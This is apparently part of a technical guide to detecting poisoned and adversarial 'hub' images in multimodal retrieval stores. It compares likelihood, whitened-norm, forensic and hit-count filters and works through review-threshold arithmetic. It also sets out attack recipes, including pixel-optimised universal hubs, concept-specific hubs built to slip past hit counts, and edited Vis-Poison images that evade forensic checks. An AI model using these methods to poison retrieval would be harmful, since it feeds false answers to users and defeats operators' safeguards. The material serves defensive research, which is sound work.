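Nobody seems to have published a comparable test on an image store. The penalty for length may weaken an image attack less than it weakened GASLITE, because a text attacker has to pick whole tokens from a fixed vocabulary, while an image attacker can change pixel values in small steps.

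Image stores also have less reason to rank by dot product. CLIP's training compares embeddings by cosine, and Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026) prove in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* that changing the embeddings' length doesn't affect such a training objective. The length of a CLIP embedding is therefore a by-product of training. Scaling all embeddings to length 1 removes the attacker's advantage and should reduce accuracy only slightly.

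An operator who keeps the dot product has to check the norm before scaling embeddings to unit length, because every norm is 1 afterwards. Ahnouch and Elaachak tested four versions of CLIP on 5,000 everyday photographs and found that raw norms had a standard deviation of only 4% to 5% of their average. An image with three times the usual norm would be obvious, but one with a norm 10% above average would not be, and it could still outrank genuine images because CLIP's cosines between a sentence and its best matches are low and close together. A cosine of 0.30 with a 10% longer embedding gives the same dot product as a cosine of 0.33 with an embedding of average length.

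### How probable the pixels are

Perplexity, the usual score for text, comes from a model that predicts each token from the ones before it. PixelCNN, a neural network that generates images, does the same with colour values, row by row:

p(image) = Π p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Researchers usually report the result in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(image) divided by the number of colour values in the image. A lower figure means a more probable image.

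In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) trained a PixelCNN on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles. They then altered test pictures to fool an image classifier, changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. People could barely see the changes, but the altered pictures typically had likelihoods under the PixelCNN several orders of magnitude lower than clean pictures did.

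To turn this into a test, Song and colleagues rank each new image among the N training images. If T of these are no more likely than the new image, then

p-value = (T + 1) / (N + 1)

If 49 of 50,000 training images are at least as unlikely as the new one, the p-value is 50/50,001, or about 0.001. A filter that flags p-values below 0.01 should flag about 1% of clean images, whatever the distribution of likelihoods, provided the clean images resemble the training images.

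The test worked best against attacks that make fairly large changes. The signal was weaker for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, which search for the smallest change that will fool the classifier. Random noise also lowered the likelihood, even though it hardly affected the classifier, so the filter might flag grainy photographs.

It is unclear how much of this applies to retrieval. The clean-label attack of Liu and colleagues allows changes of 8 to 32 colour steps, which a good pixel model should detect. But a CIFAR-10 picture has only 3,072 colour values, while a one-megapixel photograph has about three million, and the photographs in a store differ widely in camera and compression. In the closest trial on multimodal RAG, a detector that Ha and colleagues built from pixel noise and caption perplexity caught at most 10% of poisoned entries.

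PixelDefend also repairs images before classification by moving each pixel towards a more probable value. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes an attack, designed to account for this repair step, that reduced the classifier's accuracy to 9%, compared with the 46% that Song and colleagues reported for changes of the same size. The attack did not have to pass the p-value test, so the result doesn't show how hard that test is to evade. An attacker who has the pixel model could try adding likelihood to the attack's objective, much as GASLITE uses a penalty to limit length.

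### Why a high likelihood can be suspicious

A filter that flags only improbable images works only if strange images get low likelihoods. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found cases where strange images get high likelihoods instead. They trained Glow, a generative model that computes exact likelihoods, on one collection of images and tested it on another, with results given in bits per dimension.

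| Training images | New images of the same kind | Images of a different kind |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, animals and vehicles | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST, clothing | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

The model was trained without any house numbers, yet it assigned them a far higher likelihood than new pictures of animals and vehicles. The gap was 1.07 bits for each of 3,072 colour values, or about 3,300 bits in total, so the density of a typical house number was about 2³³⁰⁰ times as high. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern with PixelCNN, the model behind PixelDefend. But a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to the CIFAR-10 pictures than to house numbers.

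They attribute the gap partly to how much the pixels in each collection vary. In a simple picture with large even areas, each pixel is easy to predict from the ones before it. An attacker's page with a few words on a white background might therefore get a higher likelihood than most photographs in a store.

The most probable outcome can still be abnormal. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, yet nearly all real sequences contain about 600 heads. A likelihood filter therefore needs an upper limit as well as a lower one, although the upper limit may flag genuine pictures of fog or blank walls.

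### Distance from the average image

The Mahalanobis distance gives a likelihood-like score without a generative model. For an embedding x in a store whose average embedding is μ, the distance D is given by

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how widely the embeddings spread in each direction. In effect, D counts standard deviations. Suppose the embeddings have a standard deviation of 0.2 in one direction and 0.02 in another, with no correlation between the two, and an image lies 0.1 from the average in both. That is half a standard deviation in the first direction and five in the second, so D² = 0.25 + 25 = 25.25. Nearly all of the score comes from the direction in which images hardly vary.

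Whitening reaches the same number by another route. It rescales the embeddings so that they have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction:

w = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ), and so ‖w‖ = D

Betser, Levi and Gilboa (2025), in *Whitened CLIP as a Likelihood Surrogate of Images and Captions*, proposed using this norm to estimate how likely an image is. If the d entries of w were independent and each followed a standard normal distribution, the log-likelihood would be

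log p(w) = −½ (d log 2π + ‖w‖²)

and a longer whitened embedding would mean a less likely image. When Betser and colleagues added noise to photographs, the norms rose, and they rose further with more noise. Artworks and video-game renderings also had longer norms than photographs. Natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong scored almost the same as ordinary ones. The score may therefore react to adversarial noise, but it probably won't react to a genuine photograph with a false caption.

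Under this formula, the most likely embedding is w = 0, the average of the store, but hardly any genuine image lies there. The squares of d standard normal entries add up to about d, so typical whitened norms lie near √d, in a thin shell around the average. The shell's radius is about 22.6 for CLIP models with 512 entries and 27.7 for those with 768. A filter should flag an image with a whitened norm of 5, even though its likelihood would be higher than that of almost any genuine image.

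Some attacks aim for an average of image embeddings, which has a short whitened norm because the differences between images partly cancel out. The average of 50 independent whitened embeddings with 512 entries would have a norm of about √(512/50), or 3.2. M3Att, the attack on medical stores, aims for the average of 50 similar scans, so less would cancel out. The planted image also only approaches this target, and whitening may magnify the remaining error. Its whitened norm could therefore be short, ordinary or long, and nobody appears to have measured it.

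### Setting a cut-off for whitened norms

The thin-shell theory is a poor guide for setting cut-offs because real whitened norms vary more than five times as much as it predicts. The predicted standard deviation is 0.71, but Betser and colleagues measured 3.94 for photographs with 768-entry embeddings. They reported a close match with a theoretical value of 3.96. Ahnouch and Elaachak traced this match to an error. The 3.96 came from the formula √(d − m²), where m is the measured average norm, and whitening makes this formula agree with the measured spread for any data.

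*InfoNCE Induces Gaussian Distribution* (2026), from the same group as Whitened CLIP, argues that CLIP-style training does produce nearly Gaussian embeddings, and reports almost exactly Gaussian features in pretrained models. Ahnouch and Elaachak agree about individual entries but not about the norm of the whole embedding, which is all the score uses. The two findings are compatible. Suppose half of all images had whitened embeddings with norms 14% below √768 and the other half had norms 14% above it. Each entry would still be nearly Gaussian, but the norms would cluster around 24 and 32 instead of 27.7.

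Because of this error, a cut-off that should flag 1% of clean images under the normal model flagged 31% of them, and one meant for 0.1% flagged 27%. In the InfoSeek store of 481,782 pairs, the first cut-off would produce about 150,000 false alarms instead of 4,800. *Training-free Detection of Generated Videos via Spatial-Temporal Likelihoods* (2026), which applies the same score to video, also states that the norm can substitute for likelihood only if the normal model holds.

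The operator can fix this by setting the cut-offs from the measured norms of clean images, as PixelDefend's ranking does for pixel likelihoods. When Ahnouch and Elaachak recalibrated the score with measured norms, the 1% cut-off flagged 1.0%.

The reference images should come from the store itself. Betser and colleagues scored the same photographs using a whitening computed from those photographs and another computed from a different collection, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.69. The reference set also needs more images than the embedding has dimensions, or the covariance matrix Σ has no inverse.

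Ahnouch and Elaachak tested how well the score detects images that do not belong in a collection. The normal collection was either COCO photographs of everyday scenes or CIFAR-100's tiny pictures of animals, vehicles and many other subjects. They mixed in images from five other collections and used two encoders, a CLIP model and DINOv2, which learns from images alone. The table gives each score's AUC for detecting the foreign images.

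| Score | CLIP, COCO | CLIP, CIFAR-100 | DINOv2, COCO | DINOv2, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 89.5% | 94.7% | 97.4% | 90.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance, embeddings first scaled to length 1 | 85.3% | 94.4% | 97.3% | 95.4% |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 68.8% | 89.5% | 95.7% | 93.9% |
| Raw norm | 15.9% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 50.8% |

The Mahalanobis distance works about as well on embeddings scaled to length 1 as on raw ones, so an operator can use it in a store built for cosine similarity. The raw norm is unreliable even as a minor clue, because with CLIP, foreign images usually had shorter embeddings than COCO photographs but longer ones than CIFAR-100 pictures.

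A detector with a very high AUC can still miss many images. When the AUC was 97.4%, a cut-off that flagged 1% of normal images caught only 61% of foreign ones. This test was also easier than finding poisoned images, because a photo of a house number differs far more from holiday scenes than an altered photo of a rooster does from other rooster photos.

The whitened norm and the distance to the 20 nearest neighbours rank ordinary images similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.80. An operator who already runs a density filter would therefore learn little new from the norm about most of the store. The exception is a small, remote group of images. A density filter with a small k can miss such a group, but its images should still have a large Mahalanobis distance. This is untested, but it is probably the best reason to compute both scores.

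### Traces of editing

Vis-Poison images should pass all of these tests, because they are plausible pictures of ordinary subjects with no adversarial noise. Liang and colleagues make them in three steps. A vision-language model plans the smallest edit that would make a wrong answer true, an image-editing model makes the edit, and the vision-language model then checks that the result supports the wrong answer. In one example, the editing model turns the red downspouts of an English pub black, and in another it replaces the book in a Rembrandt self-portrait with a sword. About 73% of images passed the check on the first attempt.

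When a system retrieves an image edited this way, its model often gives the attacker's answer. Averaged over six models, this happened 87% of the time when the edit changed a colour and 54% of the time when it moved an object. Even when a model could answer correctly without any image, the poisoned image changed its answer to the attacker's 62% of the time.

Forensic detectors look for evidence that someone has altered a photograph. TruFor, for example, searches the image and its fine noise for regions that don't match the rest, and gives the whole image a score between 0 and 1. Liang and colleagues ran it on 180 poisoned images. The average score was 0.1087, far below the default threshold of 0.5, and TruFor blocked only seven images (3.89%). Given the sample size, the true rate is probably between 2% and 8%.

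These figures don't show whether a lower threshold would help, because Liang and colleagues did not report scores for clean images. If clean images average 0.02, a threshold of 0.1 might catch a useful share of the poisoned ones. If they also average about 0.11, TruFor may be unable to separate clean from poisoned images at any threshold. An operator can check this by scoring a sample of images from the store and comparing the results with scores for edited copies of the same images.

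The editing method may explain the low scores. Pasting a new foot onto a rooster leaves a boundary between two sources of noise. An AI image editor typically regenerates the whole picture, including the parts that look unchanged, so there may be no mismatched region to find. A detector for AI-generated images might do better on these edits, but it would also flag harmless generated illustrations. Editing is also a weak sign of bad intent, since shops remove backgrounds and newspapers adjust contrast.

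Checking the content worked somewhat better than looking for editing traces. Liang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 caption each of the 180 images, then ran a malicious-instruction detector on the caption and fact-checked it against the web. This blocked 41 images (22.78%). The others passed mostly because captions tend to leave out the altered detail.

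## Finding images that are retrieved for too many queries

A retrieval-count filter counts how often each image comes up in searches, whereas the filters described so far examine the image or its embedding. An image made to come up for every query will have a high count, but so will some clean images, and many attacks work without a high count.

### Hubs that nobody planted

In most vector stores, a few items, called natural hubs, are repeatedly retrieved for unrelated queries. *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (2021) showed that these hubs remain a significant problem in the embeddings used to search for images with text.

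Hubs tend to lie near the centre of the embeddings. Suppose the embeddings x and y are independent draws from one distribution with mean μ, and V is the variance summed over all entries. On average, the squared distances are

‖x − y‖² = 2V and ‖x − μ‖² = V

so the centre is closer to a typical item than another typical item is, by a factor of √2. This hardly matters with few dimensions, because every item has some neighbours at much less than the average distance. With many dimensions, nearly all distances are close to the average, and a point at the centre can be the nearest neighbour of almost everything. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, simulated this with normally distributed embeddings. With 10 entries per embedding, the centre was almost never an item's nearest neighbour. With 1,000 entries, it could be the nearest neighbour of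 every item.

Genuine items rarely lie at the centre, for the same reason that whitened embeddings lie in a thin shell around it. Even natural hubs are only somewhat more central than other items. An attacker can place an image at the centre itself, where almost no genuine items compete with it for retrieval.

### Turning any image into a hub

In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang and colleagues start with any image the attacker wants people to see, such as an advertisement, and proceed as follows:

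1. Embed 100 captions of the kind that users might type, scale each embedding to length 1 and take the average.
2. Change the image's pixels in 1,000 small steps, each of which aims to raise the cosine between the image and this average. No colour value may move by more than 16/255.
3. Add the image to the store.

Their main test used 5,000 COCO photographs, with 25,000 captions as queries, so the average photograph came first for five queries. With the encoder ImageBind, the strongest natural hub came first for 102 queries and the adversarial hub for 21,136. The right photograph ranked first for only 11% of queries, down from 48%. It still reached the top ten for 80%, down from 81%, because a single hub takes only one place in each list.

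One image can be retrieved for many queries because, in ImageBind, a photograph and its own caption have an average cosine similarity of only 0.311. The average of all the caption embeddings has a similarity of 0.454 with a typical caption, and the altered image reached 0.392. The altered image was therefore closer to most captions than the photographs they describe were.

They also explain why 100 queries are enough. If any two queries have an average cosine of ρ, the average of n queries has a cosine with a new query of about

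ρ / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The average cosine between two texts in ImageBind is 0.219. With this value, the formula gives 0.40 for 10 queries and 0.46 for 100, and the result stays below 0.47 however many queries are used. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that using more than 100 queries brought only marginal gains.

The attack is much less effective when users search with a picture. The second test used 200 bird photographs, one per species, and 5,724 others as queries. The table shows how often the hub came first or reached the top ten, averaged over 100 hubs.

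| Encoder | Typed query, first | Typed query, top 10 | Picture query, first | Picture query, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 85.1% | 99.0% | 5.5% | 87.7% |
| OpenCLIP, vision transformer | 84.4% | 98.9% | 4.1% | 90.7% |
| OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 | 97.6% | 99.7% | 20.0% | 77.7% |
| AudioCLIP | 62.0% | 87.5% | 13.3% | 66.7% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the modality gap explains the difference. The gap doesn't separate picture queries from stored pictures, so for these queries the hub competes with other pictures of the same bird that are already close to the query. The top-ten figures look high partly because ten results are 5% of a store of 200.

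Counting how often an image ranks first is also a weaker signal in image search. With OpenCLIP's vision transformer, the adversarial hub ranked first only 1.9 times as often as the strongest natural hub. Counting top-ten appearances might separate adversarial hubs from natural ones better, since the adversarial hub appeared in the top ten for 91% of queries and the average photograph for 5%, but natural hubs would also have higher counts.

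Pinecone, a vector database company, publishes an example image search application that uses its own variant of CLIP. Zhang and colleagues attacked the application without access to that model, using hubs made with OpenCLIP. On the bird photographs, the hub was the top result for 7.5% of queries and was in the top five for 31.7%.

Attackers with less knowledge produce weaker hubs, but many are still easy to notice. When Zhang and colleagues built hubs from captions of bird photographs and tested them on the COCO captions, the hubs came first for only 4.8% of queries, but that is about 1,200 queries, more than ten times as many as for the strongest natural hub. Some hubs made with three encoders and tested on a fourth came first for only about 0.1% of queries, or 25. Counting retrievals would miss those hubs, but they would also do little harm.

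### Counting hits

The Adversarial Hubness Detector, also called hubscan, is open-source software from Cisco that looks for such images in an existing store. Its main check works as follows:

1. Choose sample queries. In the developers' tests there were 10,000, half of them randomly chosen stored items and half of them the centres of clusters of stored items.
2. Retrieve the top 20 results for each query.
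3. Add up each item's hits. The sum can be weighted, for instance so that first place counts for more than twentieth.
4. Convert the sums into robust z-scores and rank the items by them.

An ordinary z-score measures how many standard deviations a value lies above the mean. One extreme hub raises both the mean and the standard deviation, which hides it. The robust version uses medians:

z = (hits − median) / (1.4826 · MAD)

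MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the values from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the values are normally distributed.

Suppose nine images have 12, 15, 17, 18, 20, 21, 23, 26 and 400 hits. The median is 20. The distances from it, in order of size, are 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 380, so the MAD is 3. The last image has

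z = (400 − 20) / (1.4826 · 3) = 380 / 4.45 ≈ 85

while the image with 26 hits has a score of 1.3. The ordinary z-score of the last image is only 2.8, and it would stay there if the image had 4,000 hits, because no value among nine can lie more than √8 standard deviations from the mean.

The formula fails in a large store. Running 10,000 queries with 20 results each produces 200,000 hits. In a store of a million images, at least 800,000 images get none, so the median and the MAD are both zero. In *When Global Gating Is Enough*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) avoid division by zero by keeping the denominator at or above the value of a single hit. Li and colleagues take the median over only the items that have at least one hit. Running more queries also helps, but takes more computing time.

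Hubscan adds further checks to the count. One measures how widely an image's hits spread over the subjects that people ask about. The scanner sorts the queries into clusters and computes the entropy of the hits. If C is the number of clusters and p꜀ is the share of the image's hits that come from cluster c, then

spread = −Σ p꜀ ln p꜀ / ln C

runs from 0, when all hits come from one cluster, to 1, when every cluster contributes equally. A photograph of sushi should have a low spread even if it is popular. The hubs that Cisco's researchers aimed at all queries had a spread of 0.92.

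The scanner also tests stability by adding random noise to the sample queries and measuring what share of its hits each image keeps. A hub should keep its hits as the queries drift to other subjects, while an ordinary image should lose them. To save time, the scanner runs this check only on the 200 images with the highest counts.

The developers' own test complicates this reading, because hits for hubs optimised against sample queries changed by less than 4%, while hits for hubs made by averaging stored items changed by up to 68%. The developers count the second result as a success because it exposes "brittle" hubs. But if ordinary images also lose hits, the test doesn't show that the check can separate brittle hubs from ordinary images. The noise was also very strong. It had 512 entries, each with a standard deviation of 0.15, so it was about 3.4 times as long as the query, and the cosine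 similarity between the noisy query and the original was only about 0.28. At the default standard deviation of 0.01, the similarity would be about 0.97.

The scanner checks for groups of near-identical items because an attacker may plant several copies of a hub, an item that is retrieved for too many queries. It compares text hashes where they exist and embeddings otherwise. It gives large groups less weight because they are often templates, but an attacker might exploit this by planting many copies.

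### Tests with planted hubs

Cisco's researchers used CLIP to embed two image collections of about 5,000 items each, Food-101 and MS-COCO, and planted ten hubs in each. They measured recall at a fixed alert budget, which is the share of items sent to a reviewer. At 0.2%, the reviewer would see the ten highest-scoring items, nine of which were planted hubs. At 0.4%, the reviewer would see 20 items, including all ten hubs.

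In a figure caption, they also claim 100% recall at a budget of 0.1%. That can't be right for these collections, because 0.1% of 5,000 is about five items, so recall could be at most about 50%. In the same caption, they place every planted hub above the 99.8th percentile, which corresponds to a budget of 0.2%, but the measured recall at that budget was 90%. The claim of 100% recall at 0.1% holds for FiQA, a collection of financial texts in which they planted only five hubs.

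On Food-101, at a 0.2% budget, the hit count alone found eight of the ten hubs, and adding the cluster spread found all ten. The full set of checks found nine. With ten hubs, a difference of one may be chance, but these figures give little reason to think that the stability and duplicate checks help against this attack.

The planted hubs were vectors, not images, and the researchers optimised them directly to be as similar as possible to 200 target queries. For a plain sum of cosines, the best vector is the average of the queries, scaled to length 1. An attacker with a real photograph has to approach that vector by changing pixels and will usually fall a little short, as Zhang and colleagues' altered image did (0.392 against 0.454). A real image may therefore get somewhat fewer hits than these vectors. This should make little difference for a universal hub, whose count in the COCO test was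 about 200 times that of the strongest natural hub.

The researchers also varied the share of planted items and measured the AUC of the hit count alone:

| Collection | Up to 2% planted | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 (images) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| MS-COCO (images) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FiQA (financial texts) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
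| PubMed (medical texts) | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| CodeSearchNet (program code) | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

An AUC of 1.00 is rounded, so a few hubs may still be missed. If two of 5,000 clean images outrank some of the hubs, the AUC is still above 0.999, but a reviewer who checks only the top ten items will miss two hubs.

The AUC falls as the share of planted items rises because the hubs displace one another from the result lists. Each query returns only 20 items, so 10,000 queries produce 200,000 hits. Ten hubs can each appear in every list, but if 30% of a store of 5,000 items are hubs, 1,500 hubs share the 200,000 hits. That is an average of at most 133 each, and some may get none. That many planted items would be easy to notice in other ways, for example by a jump in uploads.

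### Which queries to replay

A count can only find hubs for the kinds of query in the sample. Li and colleagues showed how much this matters with their Black-Hole Attack, which they tested on text. It plants vectors with harmful text attached at the centres of thousands of clusters, until the planted vectors make up about 1% of the store. In one version, the attacker has a copy of the store's embeddings and clusters the stored texts. In the other, the attacker has never seen the store and clusters questions from public collections.

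The filter drew its sample queries from the stored texts, with at least one from every cluster. It removed each item whose hit count was more than twice the median of the non-zero counts. The table shows the share of top-ten results that were planted items before and after filtering.

| Text collection | Planted among stored texts, before | After | Planted among public questions, before | After |
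|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77% | 7% | 93% | 92% |
| Natural Questions | 53% | 2% | 81% | 68% |
| MS-MARCO | 55% | 2% | 39% | 17% |

On HotpotQA, the filter nearly eliminated the first version of the attack and had almost no effect on the second. Questions and passages occupy somewhat different regions of the embedding space, even with a text encoder, so vectors placed among the questions are retrieved for real users' queries but seldom when the sample queries are passages.

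In an image store that people search with words, the queries lie far from the stored images. In ImageBind, the average cosine similarity is 0.292 between two images but 0.014 between an image and a random text. A hub moved towards the captions could therefore rank first for 85% of typed queries but for hardly any sample queries taken from the stored images. In its tests, Hubscan sampled only stored items and cluster centres as queries, and its developers warn that accuracy depends on representative queries. Its good results on Food-101 and MS-COCO suggest that the planted vectors targeted queries resembling the stored images rather than captions.

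An operator should therefore test with the kind of queries that users send, preferably past queries from the system's log. A new system without a log could use captions from a public collection. A system that accepts both text and image queries needs to count hits separately for each, because a hub for text queries may not stand out among image queries. Hubscan can separately count hits in which the query and the result are of different types, provided the operator has labelled the type of each.

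This check takes less computation than most image filters. Li and colleagues searched collections of millions of texts in 0.6 to 17 seconds with an approximate index. An exact search took between about half an hour and seven hours.

### Lowering the scores of hubs

A high count doesn't prove that anyone planted the item. Pathak and Sharma set a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary texts, then tested it on natural hubs, which they defined as the 1% of texts retrieved most often. It flagged 86% of the hubs in one collection and 94% in another, but only 1.1% of general texts such as overviews and definitions. Someone has to judge the natural hubs by other means, such as where they came from.

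Querybank normalisation avoids this decision by lowering a hub's scores without removing it. The operator collects a bank of typical queries and notes which stored images come first for at least one of them. When one of these images ranks first for a user's query q, the system ranks the images by a new score:

score(image) = exp(β · sim(q, image)) / Σ exp(β · sim(b, image))

The sum runs over the bank queries b most similar to the image, and β controls how strongly the correction acts.

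In an example with β = 20, the bank contains two queries unrelated to the user's. A universal hub has a cosine of 0.4 with all three queries. The right photograph has a cosine of 0.3 with the user's query and 0 with both bank queries. The hub's new score is e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁸) = 0.5 and the photograph's is e⁶ / (1 + 1) ≈ 202, so the photograph now ranks first.

Zhang and colleagues tested normalisation on the COCO photographs. It reduced the share of queries for which the universal hub came first from 85.1% to zero, although the hub still reached the top ten for 12%. The right photograph came first for 49.7% of queries, slightly more often than in the original store without normalisation, because the method also demotes natural hubs. Demoting natural hubs seems better than deleting them, because they are sometimes the right answer.

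The operator has to recompute the correction for every new image, or a newly added hub will go uncorrected until the next update. The bank may also need millions of queries to represent what users ask. A variant that uses only part of the bank runs more than 100 times as fast, but the same hubs reached the top ten for 45% of queries under it, even though the attack was not designed to evade the defence. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) describes a newer method that reduces natural hubs further, and reports that normalisation works considerably less well when the bank comes from a different dataset than the real queries.

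Methods that change the embedding space have had mixed results. Li and colleagues tried three against the Black-Hole Attack on text. Without any defence, planted items held 53% to 77% of the top-ten places. The best compromise subtracts the average embedding from every item and rescales the results to length 1. It cut the planted items' share to between 2% and 12%, but recall of the correct results was only 59% to 77%. The method that best preserved recall didn't weaken the attack, and planted items held 65% to 83% of the top-ten places.

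### Hubs limited to one concept

The attacker can avoid a high count by targeting fewer queries. Zhang and colleagues built such hubs in two ways. For a word-specific hub, they averaged only the captions that contain a chosen word, such as "cars". For a cluster-specific hub, they sorted the 25,000 captions into 1,000 clusters and averaged the captions in one of them. A cluster might hold captions about mountain hiking and camping that share no words. The table shows how often each hub came first with ImageBind.

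| Hub | Queries | No defence | Querybank normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | All | 85.1% | 0.0% |
| Word-specific | Containing the word | 28.6% | 22.9% |
| Word-specific | Unrelated | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Cluster-specific | In the cluster | 100.0% | 95.3% |
| Cluster-specific | Unrelated | 8.6% | 0.1% |

Normalisation did little against either kind on the targeted queries. In the example with β = 20, a concept-specific hub has a cosine of 0.4 with the user's query and, like the right photograph, 0 with both bank queries. Its score would be e⁸ / 2 ≈ 1,490, far above the photograph's 202. The operator could add queries about that concept to the bank, but would have to do so for every concept an attacker might choose.

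A simple count might do better than normalisation here. A cluster contains only about 25 captions on average, but the typical cluster-specific hub also came first for 8.6% of unrelated captions, or about 2,100 queries. That is some 20 times the count of the strongest natural hub, which came first for 102. A hub aimed at an unusual subject may attract far fewer unrelated queries than these averages suggest. Word-specific hubs are harder to find. If 200 captions contain the word, such a hub would come first for about 57 of them and about 50 unrelated ones, which is close to the strongest natural hub's count.

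Cisco's researchers found that reviewers can miss even a high-ranking hub if they check too few items. They built ten hubs for one domain, with a penalty for similarity to queries outside it, and added 15 harmless items that came up for all kinds of queries. The top ten items in a global scan included none of the domain hubs, because the harmless items took all ten places. Yet the AUC was 0.995, so a domain hub outranked, on average, all but about 0.5% of the clean items, or 25 in a store of 5,000. A reviewer who checked 50 items would probably have found most of the hubs.

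Cluster spread doesn't help identify the domain hubs because theirs was 0.06, about what an ordinary picture of one subject would have. The scan found all ten hubs when the researchers replayed only queries from the right domain.

The operator doesn't know in advance which domain to scan. Food-101 has 101 domains, so a reviewer who checked the top ten items in each could have to look at up to 1,010 items, a fifth of the store. Splitting 10,000 queries across 101 domains also leaves only about 99 for each. It makes more sense to scan a few domains where a false answer would do serious harm, such as medicines in a pharmacy's catalogue.

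Pathak and Sharma question whether counting by topic adds anything. They used 100,000 texts and about 5,600 sample queries. Their hubs were vectors optimised for one topic, with a penalty λ for being retrieved for queries on other topics. The table shows how often the hubs reached the top ten and how many each filter caught.

| Penalty λ | Top 10, all queries | Top 10, target topic | Caught by global count | Caught by topic count |
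|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.1% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 6.6% | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.1% | 25% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| 8 | Below 0.1% | 7% | 35.5% | 34.2% |

As the hubs were retrieved for fewer queries overall, they were also retrieved for fewer on the target topic, and counting retrievals within the topic never caught more hubs than counting them across all queries. Pathak and Sharma attribute this to text embeddings mostly pointing in similar directions, so a vector close to the queries on one topic is also fairly close to those on others. They found an exception in a distinct collection about COVID-19 with only 50 queries, where a hub could be effective within the topic and still evade both counts.

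They also ran Cisco's scanner on their texts, and both its global and its topic mode caught every hub. This doesn't conflict with Cisco's own result, because a threshold that flags 1% of a store of 100,000 gives a reviewer about 1,000 items, so 15 harmless hubs can't push the planted ones off the list. It is unclear whether topic counts would help more in an image store, because none of these hubs were images. ImageBind's caption embeddings have an average cosine of 0.219 and are less similar to one another than the embeddings from most of the text encoders that Pathak and Sharma tested. This should make it easier to build a hub that stays within one concept.

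### Why a poison for one query stays below the count

In a sample of n queries that each return k items, the average item in a store of N items gets nk/N hits. A poisoned image that is retrieved for a share f of queries gets nf hits. It stands out only if f is well above k/N, the average item's share.

In a store of 5,000 images with k = 20, the average image gets 40 hits from 10,000 queries. A poisoned image that is retrieved for one query in 25,000 averages 0.4 hits, so it will usually have none. Replaying more queries doesn't help, because both numbers grow at the same rate. In a much larger store, the average falls below one hit, but a single hit on a poisoned image looks the same as a hit on any other. The altered rooster image may get a few more hits from other people searching for roosters, but so do genuine photographs of roosters.

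A very strict limit can catch some of these images if the sample happens to contain several queries close to the targeted one. In tests on text, Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, found that a single planted item could still pass such a limit at upload and reach the top results for about half of the queries an attacker might target. The attack was easiest for unusual queries, which have few similar queries in the sample. A second filter, which ran at retrieval and took users' real queries into account, caught attacks that the count at upload had missed.

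## Setting thresholds and deciding when each filter runs

Every filter described so far gives an image a score or a distance, and the operator has to choose the value above which the filter raises an alert. Because poisoned images are rare in most stores, this choice mainly determines how many clean images someone has to look at.

### Ten poisoned images in a million

Suppose that a store holds a million images, ten of them poisoned, and that a filter has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags

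0.90 × 10 = 9 poisoned images

0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000 clean images

Precision is the share of flagged images that are poisoned. Here it is 9 / 10,009, or about 0.09%, so a reviewer has to look at about 1,100 images to find each poisoned one. At half a minute per image, reviewing all the flagged images would take 83 hours. For half of the flagged images to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.0009%, or nine clean images in a million. Measuring a rate that low takes hundreds of thousands of clean images, far more than most published tests used.

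An alert budget sets the amount of review work in advance. With a budget of 0.1%, the reviewer looks at the 1,000 highest-scoring images, which takes a little over eight hours. Even if all ten poisoned images are among them, precision is only 1%. After passing 99 harmless images, a reviewer may not check the hundredth closely enough to notice a small anomaly.

The same filter has much higher precision on new uploads. Suppose the operator has already reviewed the old images, and the store gains 10,000 images this month, including all ten poisoned ones. The filter flags nine of the poisoned images and about 100 clean ones, so precision is about 8%. After one full review, it makes sense to check only new images and old ones whose scores have risen.

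### Review capacity and the cost of a miss

If there is time for 1,000 reviews, the threshold is simply the 1,000th highest score. Whether to make time for more depends on what a miss costs. Suppose that each review costs $0.50 and that a filter finds the ten poisoned images at this rate:

| Images reviewed | Poisoned images found | Extra reviews per extra find | Cost per extra find |
|---|---|---|---|
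| 100 | 4 | 25 | $12.50 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 300 | $150 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 4,500 | $2,250 |

If a missed image does $1,000 of damage, going from 1,000 reviews to 10,000 isn't worth the money. If it does $10,000 of damage, it is. In general, an image is worth reviewing as long as

probability that it is poisoned × cost of a miss > cost of a review

The figures in the table are calculated for a store that has been attacked and reviewers who recognise every poisoned image. If reviewers recognise only half of the poisoned images, each find takes twice as much review. If the chance that the store has been attacked is one in ten, the expected amount of review per find is ten times as high.

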